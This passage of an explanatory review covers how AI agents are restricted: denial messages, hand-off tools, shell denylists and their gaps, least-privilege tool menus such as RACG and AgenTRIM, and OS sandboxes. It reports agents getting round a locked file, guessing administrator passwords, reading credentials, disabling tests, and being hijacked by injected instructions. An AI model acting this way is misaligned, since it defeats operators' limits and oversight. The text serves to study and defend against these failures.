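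One written rule, a sentence or two long, therefore lowered *s* in this setting from about 0.9 to roughly zero for two models and to 0.13 for the third. However, zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

A notice at the point of access can also stop agents. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents with a harmless maintenance task connected to a server that displayed a notice denying them access. All of them stopped, whereas all of them completed the task when there was no notice. When the system prompt claimed that the owner had authorised the work, the most capable model went ahead despite the notice, but agents running in Claude Code gave the notice more weight and still stopped. Because models weigh a notice against the other text they are given, a prompt injection containing a false authorisation could lead them to ignore it.

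The program can also explain a refusal after it happens. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against a policy, returned either a bare denial or one that named the missing requirement. Naming the requirement reduced blocked calls across five models from 983 to 719. Agents also more often met the requirement, for instance by getting the user's confirmation, and then repeated the call successfully, but these recoveries rose only from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. *MetaPermit* (2026) compares three kinds of denial in 70 attack cases. Agents went on to complete the user's task in 50% of cases with an explained denial, 32.5% with a generic one and 34.9% with a silent one.

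Both results show agents returning to permitted ways of working. They are only indirect evidence about substitution, because an agent that makes fewer blocked calls may have given up on the effect or found a route the check doesn't cover.

*KAIJU* (2026), another design for controlling tool calls, instead returns only a generic error, because a model that sees the reason for a refusal can rephrase its command, try a different tool or probe the limits of the policy. This argument is strongest when an outsider controls the agent, since the explanation then helps the attacker. In the MetaPermit comparison, no attack succeeded with either explained or generic denials, and about 3% succeeded with silent ones. But that test reran a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show what would happen with an attacker who studies each refusal and tries again.

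The email company can probably get most of the benefit by stating the rule and the permitted alternative without revealing how its check detects a violation. A message such as "This assistant may not contact clients; save a draft for a colleague" removes the misunderstanding and gives an attacker very little information. If the company has also closed the outbound network, it has less reason for secrecy, because knowing the rule doesn't open another route.

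### Letting the agent hand the task back

An explanation doesn't help an agent that still believes it must finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving agents a legitimate way out would help. They added faults to 102 software-repair tasks. Only someone outside the environment could fix six of these faults, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. Eight models attempted the tasks with a budget of 80 steps, once with the basic tools and once with an added tool for handing the problem to a person.

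After 7.5 steps on average, agents with the basic tools had enough evidence to know they needed outside help. They then made another 38.9 tool calls. They used up their whole budget in 34.0% of runs, and in 3.89% they made an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling the tests they were supposed to pass. The hand-off tool lowered these rates to 6.7% and 0.68%. Every unsafe request in the comparison came after the agent had enough evidence to know it was stuck, which suggests that the best time to intervene is early in a blocked task.

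The 3.89% can't be compared directly with the 87% to 94% in the locked-file test because the two studies count different things. Chen, Zhao and colleagues treat an attempt to restore write permission as part of diagnosing the fault, while Lim and Neo treat it as getting round the lock. A company that wants the lock respected should use Lim and Neo's stricter count, under which the benefit of a hand-off tool is unknown.

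The benefit also varied by model. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of blocked runs. The tool cut this by 13.6 percentage points, but Flash still accounted for 24 of the 29 remaining runs with an unsafe request. Qwen3-Coder-30B handed over only 19.7% of the tasks it couldn't finish. In a separate test, an automatic reminder when the evidence had built up raised its hand-offs from 16.3% to 42.5%. Some agents also gave up too soon. GPT-5.6 Terra's success on tasks with a temporary fault fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, partly because in nine runs it handed over a problem that would have cleared after two failed calls.

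The tool came with instructions to use it for problems the agent couldn't resolve, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions. The agents could end a task and mark the result as unverified before the tool existed, so explicit permission to leave work unfinished may have mattered more than the tool itself.

Restrictions can themselves create tasks of this kind. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security policies, checks for tasks that the strictest policy has made impossible. It replays the known solution under that policy and, if that fails, tries to write one that complies. Before the email company removes the send tool, it could similarly go through the assistant's regular jobs and check which ones the assistant could still finish. "Get the client's answer by Friday" would fail the check, and the company should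 reword it or give it to a person.

Some substitution is harmless and even useful. If a client's website is down, the assistant may reasonably take the phone number from an old email. *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of agents that meet obstacles on the web, allows for this. It first checks the log of network requests for prohibited actions, then judges whether the agent disclosed that it had used a different source. An estimate of *s* needs to make the same distinction, or it will count the use of the old email as a failure of the restriction.

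## Blocking shell commands by name

An agent with a shell can run any program on the computer, so blocking one command may leave hundreds of alternatives. Coding agents still rely heavily on lists of commands. Before a command runs, the program around the model checks it against up to three lists. The program blocks commands on the denylist, runs those on the allowlist without asking, and sends those on the ask list to a person or a second model for a decision. It usually sends commands that are on none of the lists for a decision too.

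Products differ in how they settle conflicts between the lists. Suppose a company denies `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, and later adds a broader rule that allows every git command. In Claude Code, `git push` stays blocked, because the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Codex similarly applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. OpenCode's *Permissions* says that the last matching rule applies, so the later rule would allow `git push`. OpenCode's built-in policy also begins by allowing everything, so a shell command runs if no other rule covers it.

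### A rule matches text

A rule matches the text of a command, but the harm comes from what the command does, which the gate has to predict before the command runs. Claude Code splits a chain of commands, checks each part, and ignores certain prefixes, such as one that sets a time limit. Codex also splits simple chains, but it treats a script with loops or variables as one long command. Even so, Anthropic says a deny rule covers "the invocation Claude usually produces" and warns that it is not a security boundary around the program.

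Rules about files have the same weakness. A Claude Code rule against reading a particular file applies to the agent's file-reading tools and to the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

One GitHub project's denylist has six rules, each of which stops a common command from displaying files of environment variables. These files often contain passwords, and the developers clearly wanted to keep agents from reading them. But other standard programs can display the same files, and none of the six rules blocks those programs.

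### Defining a gap in a list

Identifying a gap in a list of blocked commands requires first deciding what the list was supposed to block. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, define an *operation* as a change in the state of the system. A command that takes the system from state *s* to state *s′* performs operation *o* when *s′* = *o*(*s*), which can be tested by comparing the two states. Two commands with different names and inner workings perform the same operation if they leave the same result.

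With "command" meaning a program together with its arguments, the other definitions are:

- A list *blocks* an operation if it matches at least one command that performs it.
- It *fully blocks* the operation if it matches every command that performs it.
- It *incompletely blocks* the operation if it matches at least one such command and misses at least one.

The paper's formula for full blocking contains a stray negation sign, but the explanation below it makes this meaning clear.

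An operation doesn't count against a list that has no rule about it. For example, a list with no rule about the project's README file hasn't failed when the agent reads that file. For everything else, Chen and Lin infer what the list's authors intended from its rules. They assume that authors who care about an operation will name at least one command for it and won't block more than they need to.

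### Testing 1,709 denylists

Chen and Lin studied seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. Reading counts as a change of state because the file's contents appear in the command's output.

Their program, ShellSieve, gives a language model the documentation for each command in a standard Debian Linux installation and prompts it to list which of the seven operations the command can perform by itself, and with which arguments. Because the model's answers may be wrong, ShellSieve runs each suggestion in a sandbox and inspects the result. To test reading, for example, it puts a unique string in a file and checks whether the string appears in the output. To test a change of permissions, it starts with permissions different from those the command should set, so a command that does nothing can't pass. If a suggestion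 fails, the model receives the error message and can revise the suggestion up to five times.

ShellSieve applies the same steps to the commands in each denylist to find out which operations the list blocks. It then looks for other commands on the system that perform those operations but that the list doesn't match.

The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, which an attacker could afford as easily as a defender. Attackers may not have to guess the rules, since many projects keep their denylist in the same repository as their code.

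The lists came from GitHub projects and contained 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. Claude Code accounted for 1,000 of the lists, OpenCode for 573 and Codex for 136. For each of the seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely. Lists from the most popular projects did best on four of the seven, but there were only 11 of these lists, so this may be chance.

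The table gives the number of commands that an incomplete list would still need to add in order to block each operation fully.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing the owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |
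| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

### Which effects a list can cover

Trying to block file reads by listing every command that can perform them is hopeless. Most useful programs read files, and even the best of the incomplete lists missed 200 commands. A complete list would also interfere with almost any programming task. A rule that names both the command and the protected file reduces this interference, since the command still works on other files. However, the rule then misses any command that reaches the file without naming it.

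Few programs change permissions, so a blocklist for that action needs only three additions on average, and somebody could reasonably finish and check it in an afternoon. Deletion falls in between, since adding 54 commands is tedious but possible. The list's author would have to repeat the search whenever somebody installs new software.

The counts also cover only programs that are already installed, and an agent can write new ones. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to rebuild a mirror of a project. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. A mistake in that script's safeguards caused it to delete 48,218 files the developer needed. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, a rule against the usual deletion command might not have helped,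 because the gate would have checked only the command that started the script.

An allowlist fails more safely when an entry is missing, but many programs have both harmless and harmful uses, and allowing a program by name allows all of its uses. Claude Code partly addresses this by checking a command's options. It runs a common file-search program without asking when the program only searches, but a general rule allowing that program doesn't cover options that delete files or run other commands. Claude Code also asks when it can't fully parse a command or when the command exceeds 10,000 characters.

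### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps and found support for two. The first is that authors don't know the missing commands exist. If so, obscure commands should be missing more often than familiar ones. Using Debian's popularity rankings, Chen and Lin found this pattern for every operation except deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

Their second explanation is that list authors deliberately leave out commands with several uses because the agent needs them for harmless work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for single-purpose commands. The effect is small by the conventional scale Chen and Lin cite. If a command is picked at random from each group, the multi-purpose command gets past more lists about 65% of the time.

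That result doesn't show that the omissions were deliberate. Even if they were all accidental, a command with several uses would have more chances to be a gap, because more lists will target at least one of its operations. The comparison also covers only 144 commands, fewer than the 222 that the paper counts as missing from one list for reading alone, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

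Chen and Lin reject the third explanation, that the missing commands hide what they can do. They compared commands whose short community-written guides mention an operation with commands whose guides don't. Gaps made up 40.1% of the first group and 5.7% of the second, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a command whose guide mentions deleting files can usually delete them, while most other commands can't and so could never be gaps in a rule against deletion. The comparison does show that rule authors could have found many of the missing commands in ordinary documentation.

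Experts miss commands too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that this mode sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would skip the review. Chen and Lin tested which programs Claude Code treats this way and found that the list lacked a standard program that can also run arbitrary code. An allow rule for that program would therefore have skipped the review. They reported the gap to Anthropic, which was still considering it when they wrote the paper.

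### How far the numbers reach

A command that a denylist misses still has to pass the rest of the gate, where somebody may refuse it, although Chen and Lin cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of requests. In Codex, command rules govern only what runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox still limits everything else. The figures of 69.0% to 98.6% measure only the denylists.

Chen and Lin call their results a lower bound because the model that suggests commands will have overlooked some. This is true of the number of alternatives, but their share of faulty lists could be too high if they misjudged what the lists' writers wanted to block. For example, they seem to count a rule against deleting a whole folder at once as an attempt to prevent all file deletion, even if its writer was happy for the agent to delete single files. They also treat a list meant to stop the agent from running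 code as an attempt to block several file operations, and then find gaps in its coverage of each one.

All the counts come from one Linux image with its default software, so a developer's own machine could have far more commands. The study also leaves out network effects, since testing them would have required simulated servers. It therefore gives no estimate for the email company, whose main concern is what leaves through the network.

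### Keeping a list against accidents

A short denylist can still prevent accidents. An agent about to delete the wrong folder has no reason to pick an unusual command, so it will probably use the common one, which is the most likely to be on the list. For this kind of mistake, *a*, the share of the harm that goes through the blocked route, may be close to 1. But an outsider who hijacks the agent and has read the list can choose a command that isn't on it.

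Product documentation and teaching material recommend the lists as protection against accidents. Docker's *Permissions* describes such rules as a way to prevent accidental operations, and tells users not to rely on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, calls them "guardrails against accidents". The instructor's own settings allow every shell command except for about 20 denied patterns, which cover disasters such as erasing a disk or overwriting a project's shared history. The slides warn students not to copy these settings, because the instructor also backs up all important work elsewhere and reviews the agent's changes.

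Agents make enough mistakes to justify some protection. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model with harmless but vague instructions for operating software systems. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed something it shouldn't have or acted more broadly or destructively than intended. On file-management tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. Part of the reason, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), is that users rarely say which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to work it out from context.

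A denylist would catch only some of these mistakes. No sensible list will stop an agent from using an ordinary editing command on the wrong file, because the same command is correct most of the time. The best commands to block are those that can do a lot of damage and that the agent rarely needs, such as those that format a disk. A rule against one of these would rarely interfere with the agent's work, so it is worth having even if it covers only the usual wording.

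The agent may also respond to the block by finding another command that causes the same accident. A Codex rule can include a reason, which Codex may show in the rejection message, and OpenAI recommends including an alternative where one exists. Writing a sentence of explanation is much easier than writing another 54 deny rules. A written rule stopped most of the circumvention in Lim and Neo's locked-file test, but that rule was in the project's instructions, so a rejection message may work less well.

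## Giving an agent only the tools its task needs

An operator can give an agent only the tools its task needs, instead of allowing everything and blocking some actions with a denylist. An agent that never receives a shell can't run the shell commands a denylist would have missed.

### Five places to set the limit

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. The examples here are for the email assistant.

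| Level | What the operator limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent can see | An assistant that only summarises mail has no send tool |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the call | The send tool works only once a draft exists |
| Argument | What the call may contain | A reply can go only to the person who wrote |
| Data | How much comes back | A client lookup returns an address but no payment history |
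| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A helper that reads invoices can't pay them |

Limiting which tools an agent has is the simplest of these, but Surapani and colleagues warn that it leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. An assistant whose only risky tool is the send tool can still send the whole client list to anyone.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a control that trims private data the tool doesn't need from the arguments of each call, after the agent has filled them in and before the tool runs. This works best if the tool's definition marks the minimum data it requires. Without those marks, the control relies on which fields are required and which are optional, a weaker guide because a required text field can hold almost anything.

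Delegation to a second agent is easy to overlook, since that agent may have its own credentials. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that sub-agents may delegate further, so authority can pass along a chain in which every agent is open to attack.

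Permissions at any level can also be temporary. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a minimal standing role, with extra permissions that last only as long as the workflow that needs them. It says teams usually do the opposite. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick, then grants more write access than intended so the agent can fix the problems it finds, and nobody narrows the role once the agent works.

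### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A fixed tool list has to cover every step of a task. If the assistant needs the send tool at the end, it also has that tool while it reads mail from strangers. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), a method that draws up a new list before each step.

RACG requires a *contract* for every tool. Besides a description, the contract records:

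- the facts that must be in place before the tool can run (its preconditions)
- the facts it establishes (its effects)
- its cost, which was 1 for every tool in the tests
- its risk level
- the authorizations it needs, such as a confirmed recipient

Read-only tools are low-risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as creating a draft or moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools that send, delete, share or pay are high-risk. Two people labelled the tools for the tests, and where they disagreed, the higher-risk label applied.

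Let *K* be the set of facts known so far, *R* a tool's preconditions and *A* its authorizations. A low-risk tool is admissible if *R* ⊆ *K*, meaning that every precondition is among the known facts. A medium- or high-risk tool also needs *A* ⊆ *K*.

That rule would be useless if the words "recipient confirmed" in an email were enough to authorize a reply to it. RACG therefore allows only trusted tools to establish an authorization, such as a prompt the user must answer or a check the system performs. Tools that copy or summarise outside text can add ordinary facts but not authorizations.

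Before each step, RACG goes through the following procedure:

1. It searches for the path from the known facts to the goal with the lowest score.
2. It takes the tools that can run next on that path.
3. It drops any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorizations are missing.
4. If no tools are left, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing authorization. If there isn't one, it shows no risky tool and asks for outside help.

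A path's score is its total cost plus λ times its total risk, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ. Suppose each call has a cost of 1, and one path reaches the goal with one high-risk call and another with three read-only calls. Their scores are 1 + 4λ and 3, so RACG selects the longer path when λ is above 0.5. At the default of λ = 2, the scores are 9 and 3.

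The paper's main example is the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it." At first the assistant knows only the folder and the sender's name, so it sees the search tool. Once it has found the message, it sees the reading tool. Reading the message establishes `recipient_confirmed`, which RACG takes from the message's verified metadata, not its text. The assistant then sees the drafting tool, and finally the send tool. An injected instruction to forward the thread has no effect while the assistant is reading, because the assistant has no send tool to call.

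The protection weakens at the last step. The fact `recipient_confirmed` is either present or absent and doesn't specify Dana's address. If her email contained an injected line, that line is still in the conversation when the send tool appears, and it could cause the model to fill in another recipient. The paper acknowledges that RACG doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorized tool. The email company would need a separate rule that restricts the recipient argument to Dana's address.

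Some authorizations are also weaker than they sound. In the test registry, an agent can establish `deletion_approved` just by reading an email, even if no person has agreed to delete it.

### How well the gate worked

The tests used a registry of 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. They included 102 ordinary tasks and 80 in which a high-risk tool was tempting but not yet authorized. Each of those 80 tasks had three versions of an injected instruction, for a total of 240 attacks. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed an injected instruction whenever the tool needed for it was visible.

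| Tools on the menu | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those whose preconditions hold | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks. The last two rows have nearly the same tool count, but only RACG stopped every attack. Both results are further evidence that the number of visible tools is a poor measure of risk.

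RACG completed every task at λ = 2. At λ = 0.5 it still stopped every attack but completed only 89% of the tasks, because it kept choosing a short path through a dangerous tool that the gate then blocked. So in these tests the gate provided the safety, and λ mainly determined whether the agent found another way to finish.

Seven hosted models then replaced the simple program: three Claude models, three of Amazon's Nova models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. With the shortest-path menu, each model made the injected high-risk call in 25% of attacks. With RACG, none of them made that call, and all seven completed every task that needed an authorized action.

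The seven identical rates probably reflect the tool menus more than the models. Exactly 20 of the 80 tasks (25%) had a dangerous shortcut, and the test forced models to pick a tool where the service supported doing so. A model that sees only the dangerous tool and must choose one can't show any resistance. The paper concedes that this rate reflects the design of its tasks and lists the lack of an independent benchmark as its most important gap.

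A further 240 attacks broke the rule about trusted tools and let the injected text write the missing authorization into the known facts. RACG's failure rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as with no gate. The paper doesn't break this figure down by model. The rate presumably didn't rise further because RACG still hid tools that weren't on the path to the goal. Anyone adopting this design should first read the contracts to check which tools can establish each authorization, which doesn't require running the agent.

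### Filtering after the agent has chosen

Contracts for a hundred tools take a lot of work, and one mistake can expose a dangerous tool. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) requires only a label of low or high risk for each tool. By default, a tool is high-risk if it makes lasting changes outside the agent, and low-risk if it only reads.

At each step, the agent proposes the calls it wants to make, and AgenTRIM then sets the menu:

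- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool.
- If they are all high-risk, it can use only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal is mixed, it can use only low-risk tools and has to propose the others again later.

An injected agent that proposes only the send tool would pass this filter, because the agent's proposal determines which tools it can choose from. The protection comes from a second model, which must approve every high-risk call. This model sees a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far, but not the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked agent can't use that reasoning to persuade it. The summary does draw on what the tools returned, so outside text may still influence the second model.

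Betser and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks and 629 versions of those tasks that include attacks. The tasks take place in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack environments.

| | No defence | AgentDojo's tool filter | AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 24.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 71.1% | 62.8% | 77.1% |
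| Tasks completed under attack | 60.4% | 56.9% | 69.2% |

Restrictions do not usually increase the number of completed tasks. Agents without AgenTRIM often called the same tool repeatedly, and the progress summaries seem to have stopped this, since completion fell significantly when Betser and colleagues removed the summaries. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, completion without attacks fell from 67.4% to 66.0%. AgenTRIM also took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost twice as much.

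AgentDojo's attacks predate AgenTRIM, so these results don't show how well it would resist an attacker who had studied its rules. The main source of successful attacks against AgenTRIM was a single injection that told the agent to visit a website. It appeared in all 21 Slack tasks and worked about half the time, because the tool for reading web pages was labeled low-risk and the second model never received the call.

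For the email company, that label would be a serious mistake, since a web request can carry client details out. Betser and colleagues let operators change the labels, but labelling every tool high-risk sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. One label for the whole tool is too coarse here, because the agent fetches a known supplier's page and a web address from a stranger's email with the same tool, changing only the arguments.

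Betser and colleagues also assume that removing tools from an agent never increases risk. Removing a tool doesn't expand what the agent can do, but it may lead the agent to take a substitute route that does more harm than the original.

### Finding out what a tool really does

RACG and AgenTRIM both depend on accurate information about what each tool does. AgenTRIM checks this by running each tool and comparing its inputs and outputs with its description. This check could miss a tool that writes a file correctly but also reports its use to an outside server, because its inputs and outputs may look normal.

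*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described only as writing content to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the content's length to a metrics service. Even that may be too much for a programmer working on confidential code, and a model can't take account of an effect that the description leaves out.

A system from Brown University analyses a tool's code without running it. It follows every path the code could take and produces a *synopsis*, a list of effects such as writing to files or sending data over the network. The agent's program compares the synopsis with the user's policy before each call. A tool that has no outside effects can run under any policy.

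The analysis can't determine which file a tool will write to, because the model supplies the path only when it makes the call. If the policy allows writing in just one folder, a check based on the synopsis alone would have to reject every tool that writes files. Adam and colleagues solve this with small sandboxes inside the tool's code, one around each effect. Each call has its own settings, so the same tool can write to one folder for one request and another for the next. The tool's developer has to add the sandboxes, and the code analysis verifies that none is missing and that nothing in the tool alters the settings.

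The study compared four set-ups in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, an agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
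| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The three scenarios show that the design can work but don't measure how often it will. The test replayed saved sessions and assumed that a correct policy was available for each request. Obtaining such a policy may be the hardest part in practice. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse this way than Python or JavaScript. It limits web access by domain, so it can't distinguish reading a post on a social media site from publishing one. A remote tool server would also have to prove that it is running the code that was analysed.

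RACG relies on its contracts, AgenTRIM on risk labels and a second model's judgment, and the Brown system on the policy. A company with a dozen tools could write RACG's contracts in a day or two. Code analysis is more useful for tools from outside suppliers, if their code is available.

### When hiding a tool removes the effect

Removing a tool from an agent's menu prevents an effect only if the menu includes every function the agent can call and no combination of the remaining tools can produce that effect.

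The first condition fails if the program hides a tool but still accepts a call to it by name. RACG's guarantee explicitly assumes that the program rejects such calls. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) reports a test of this in OpenHands, a program that runs coding agents. A server added an arithmetic tool during a session and later removed it, and OpenHands refused the next call to it. But a report file from earlier in the session stayed readable. If the email assistant has already saved the client list to a file, withdrawing the lookup tool won't remove its access to the list.

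An operator also needs to know which tools an agent has. Betser and colleagues tested ways of listing them on agents given random selections from a pool of 20 tools. Reading the code and then running each tool found 99.7% of the tools, while asking the agent for a list and then running each tool found 93.8%. When the researchers deleted half the tools from the list, a model searching for the missing ones recovered only about a fifth.

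*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes the second condition. Let *M* be the set of things the agent can do directly, and let cl(*M*), the *closure* of *M*, be everything it can achieve by combining them. If *F* is the set of forbidden effects, *M* is safe when cl(*M*) ∩ *F* = ∅, meaning no combination leads to a forbidden effect.

Removing a tool can't give an agent a new ability, so every subset of a safe set of tools is also safe. But two safe sets can be unsafe together. For example, an assistant can't disclose a client list if it can read the list but contact nobody, or if it can fetch web pages but has never seen the list. An assistant with both tools can disclose it. A diagram made of single arrows may not show this because the effect requires both tools at once, so the diagram needs an extra node for the combination.

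Showing the agent the two tools at different steps doesn't solve the problem either, because the client list stays in the conversation after the lookup tool is removed. The company has to leave out one of the tools for the whole task or use a rule that tracks the data.

The request "Summarize Dana's budget email" meets both conditions. The assistant needs tools to search for the message, read it and summarise it. If the program accepts only those calls, the assistant can't send or delete anything, whatever order it makes them in. An injected line in the email can still make the summary false, but it can't make the assistant forward the thread, however well it is written. The company should also check that whatever displays the summary doesn't automatically load web addresses from it, because loading them could also leak data.

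In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent with a shell to list its tools during one session and sort them into ten classes of effect. The agent listed 143 tools. Only 43 were visible at the start, and the other 100 appeared after the agent used a search function to load more. An operator who reviewed only the initial tools would have missed about 70% of the total, although those 43 already covered all ten classes.

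For each effect, Takashita then worked out what would happen if the operator removed every tool that could produce it except the shell. Five of the ten effects would still be possible: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets stored in the environment. Removing the tools would prevent the other five, such as contacting a person or publishing something, only because they required credentials that the shell didn't have.

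Removing only the shell would have done even less. It would have stopped the agent from reading secrets, but each of the other nine effects was still possible with at least one other tool. To cut off network access by removing tools from the menu, the operator would have had to remove the shell and six others.

These counts come from one session, and the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions. The inventory also ignores permission checks on individual calls, so it shows which effects the agent had a tool for, but not which calls the program would have allowed. The classification of the shell is fairly reliable, though, because the effects assigned to it are ordinary uses of a shell.

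The effect of removing tools also depends on which credentials the agent can reach. The shell could read secrets stored in the environment. If one of those had been the password to a mail account, the agent could have used the shell to contact people even with the messaging tools removed.

Even without a shell, an agent with a broad credential may still be able to do what a removed tool did. Suppose the email company removes the send tool, but the login behind the reading tool also permits sending. Any other tool that can use this login, such as a general one for calling web services, can then send mail. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need, so the agent may send mail this way even if nobody attacks it.

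The remedy is to give the agent a read-only login. Microsoft recommends that every service, in this case the mail server, check the agent's permissions on each call.

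## Closing a class at the operating system and the network

Coding agents usually need a shell to compile programs and run tests. An operator who can't remove the shell can still limit what its commands do by running them in a sandbox.

### How the operating system refuses an action

To write to a disk or use a network card, a program has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Chen and Lin found dozens of Debian commands that can delete a file, but all of them depend on the same few system calls.

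On Linux, a sandbox usually starts by limiting which files a process can see and change. The kernel can give a process its own *namespace*, a private version of one part of the system. In a private file namespace, the sandbox can make the whole disk read-only except the project folder, and hide some folders entirely. A process namespace hides programs running outside the sandbox, so a command can't stop the user's browser or take control of another program. A network namespace can leave the process with no connection to the outside.

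Most sandboxes add a system-call filter, which blocks whole kinds of request. The filter can check only the type of call and its raw arguments. For a file, the argument is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name stored there. It can therefore block all network connections but can't restrict access to one folder, which is why the file view is a separate layer. Every process that a sandboxed command starts inherits all of these limits.

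Suppose an agent is allowed to write only in a project folder, and it receives an injected instruction to add a line to the user's shell startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

1. The model requests a shell command, and the agent's program starts it inside the sandbox.
2. The command starts a script, which inherits the limits.
3. The script asks the kernel to open the startup file for writing.
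4. The kernel looks up the file in the script's own file view, finds it in a read-only area, and returns an error.

A text editor or a copying program would get the same error, since it would have to make the same request in step 3.

The script then tries to send a list of clients to a web server. It must first request a *socket*, its end of a network connection, from the kernel. The filter blocks this request before the script can name the server. If a mistake in the filter let the request through, the script would still have no route out of its network namespace.

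### What Codex allows by default

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026) explains how the company chose the limits for its coding agent. A user selects a *permission profile*, a named set of file and network rules. The table shows the built-in `:workspace` profile, which lets Codex edit a project.

| | Default | OpenAI's reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Writable | Codex can edit code without asking each time | Other software may later run what Codex wrote |
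| `.git` and `.codex` inside it | Read-only | Codex can't change its own settings or the scripts that git runs automatically | Saving a commit needs extra permission |
| Rest of the disk | Readable wherever the user has access | Compilers and build tools need files from outside the project | Codex can read passwords and keys stored there |
| Network | Blocked | Commands can't upload what they read | Commands can't download software the project needs |

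System folders for temporary files are also writable, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists an `.agents` folder as read-only.

These defaults depend on each other. Letting commands read nearly the whole disk is acceptable mainly because they can't send anything out. A user who allows network access to install one library also makes every readable key easier to steal, even though the file rules stay the same.

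When a command needs more access than the profile gives, Codex asks for approval. In its own set-up, OpenAI lets some common, harmless commands, such as one that lists proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. These exceptions work by matching a command's text, so an exception that is too broad has the same problems as a command list.

The profile also covers only commands that run on the user's machine. Connected apps, outside tool servers and browser control have their own settings, so the email company would need a separate rule for a send tool on a supplier's server. Web search is separate too. By default, it returns results from an index OpenAI maintains, which reduces the risk from live pages, but OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results.

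### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex uses a separate driver for each operating system to translate the same profile into different rules. On macOS, the driver writes rules for Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, and starts the command under them. If Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen profile, Codex refuses to run the command.

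*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux version of the sandbox, which used a system-call filter to block the network and a kernel feature called Landlock to limit where commands could write. Codex now builds the namespaces with a program called bubblewrap, keeps the filter, and falls back on Landlock where necessary. According to Mintlify, Codex first makes the whole disk read-only, then makes the project folder writable, and finally makes the protected folders inside it read-only again.

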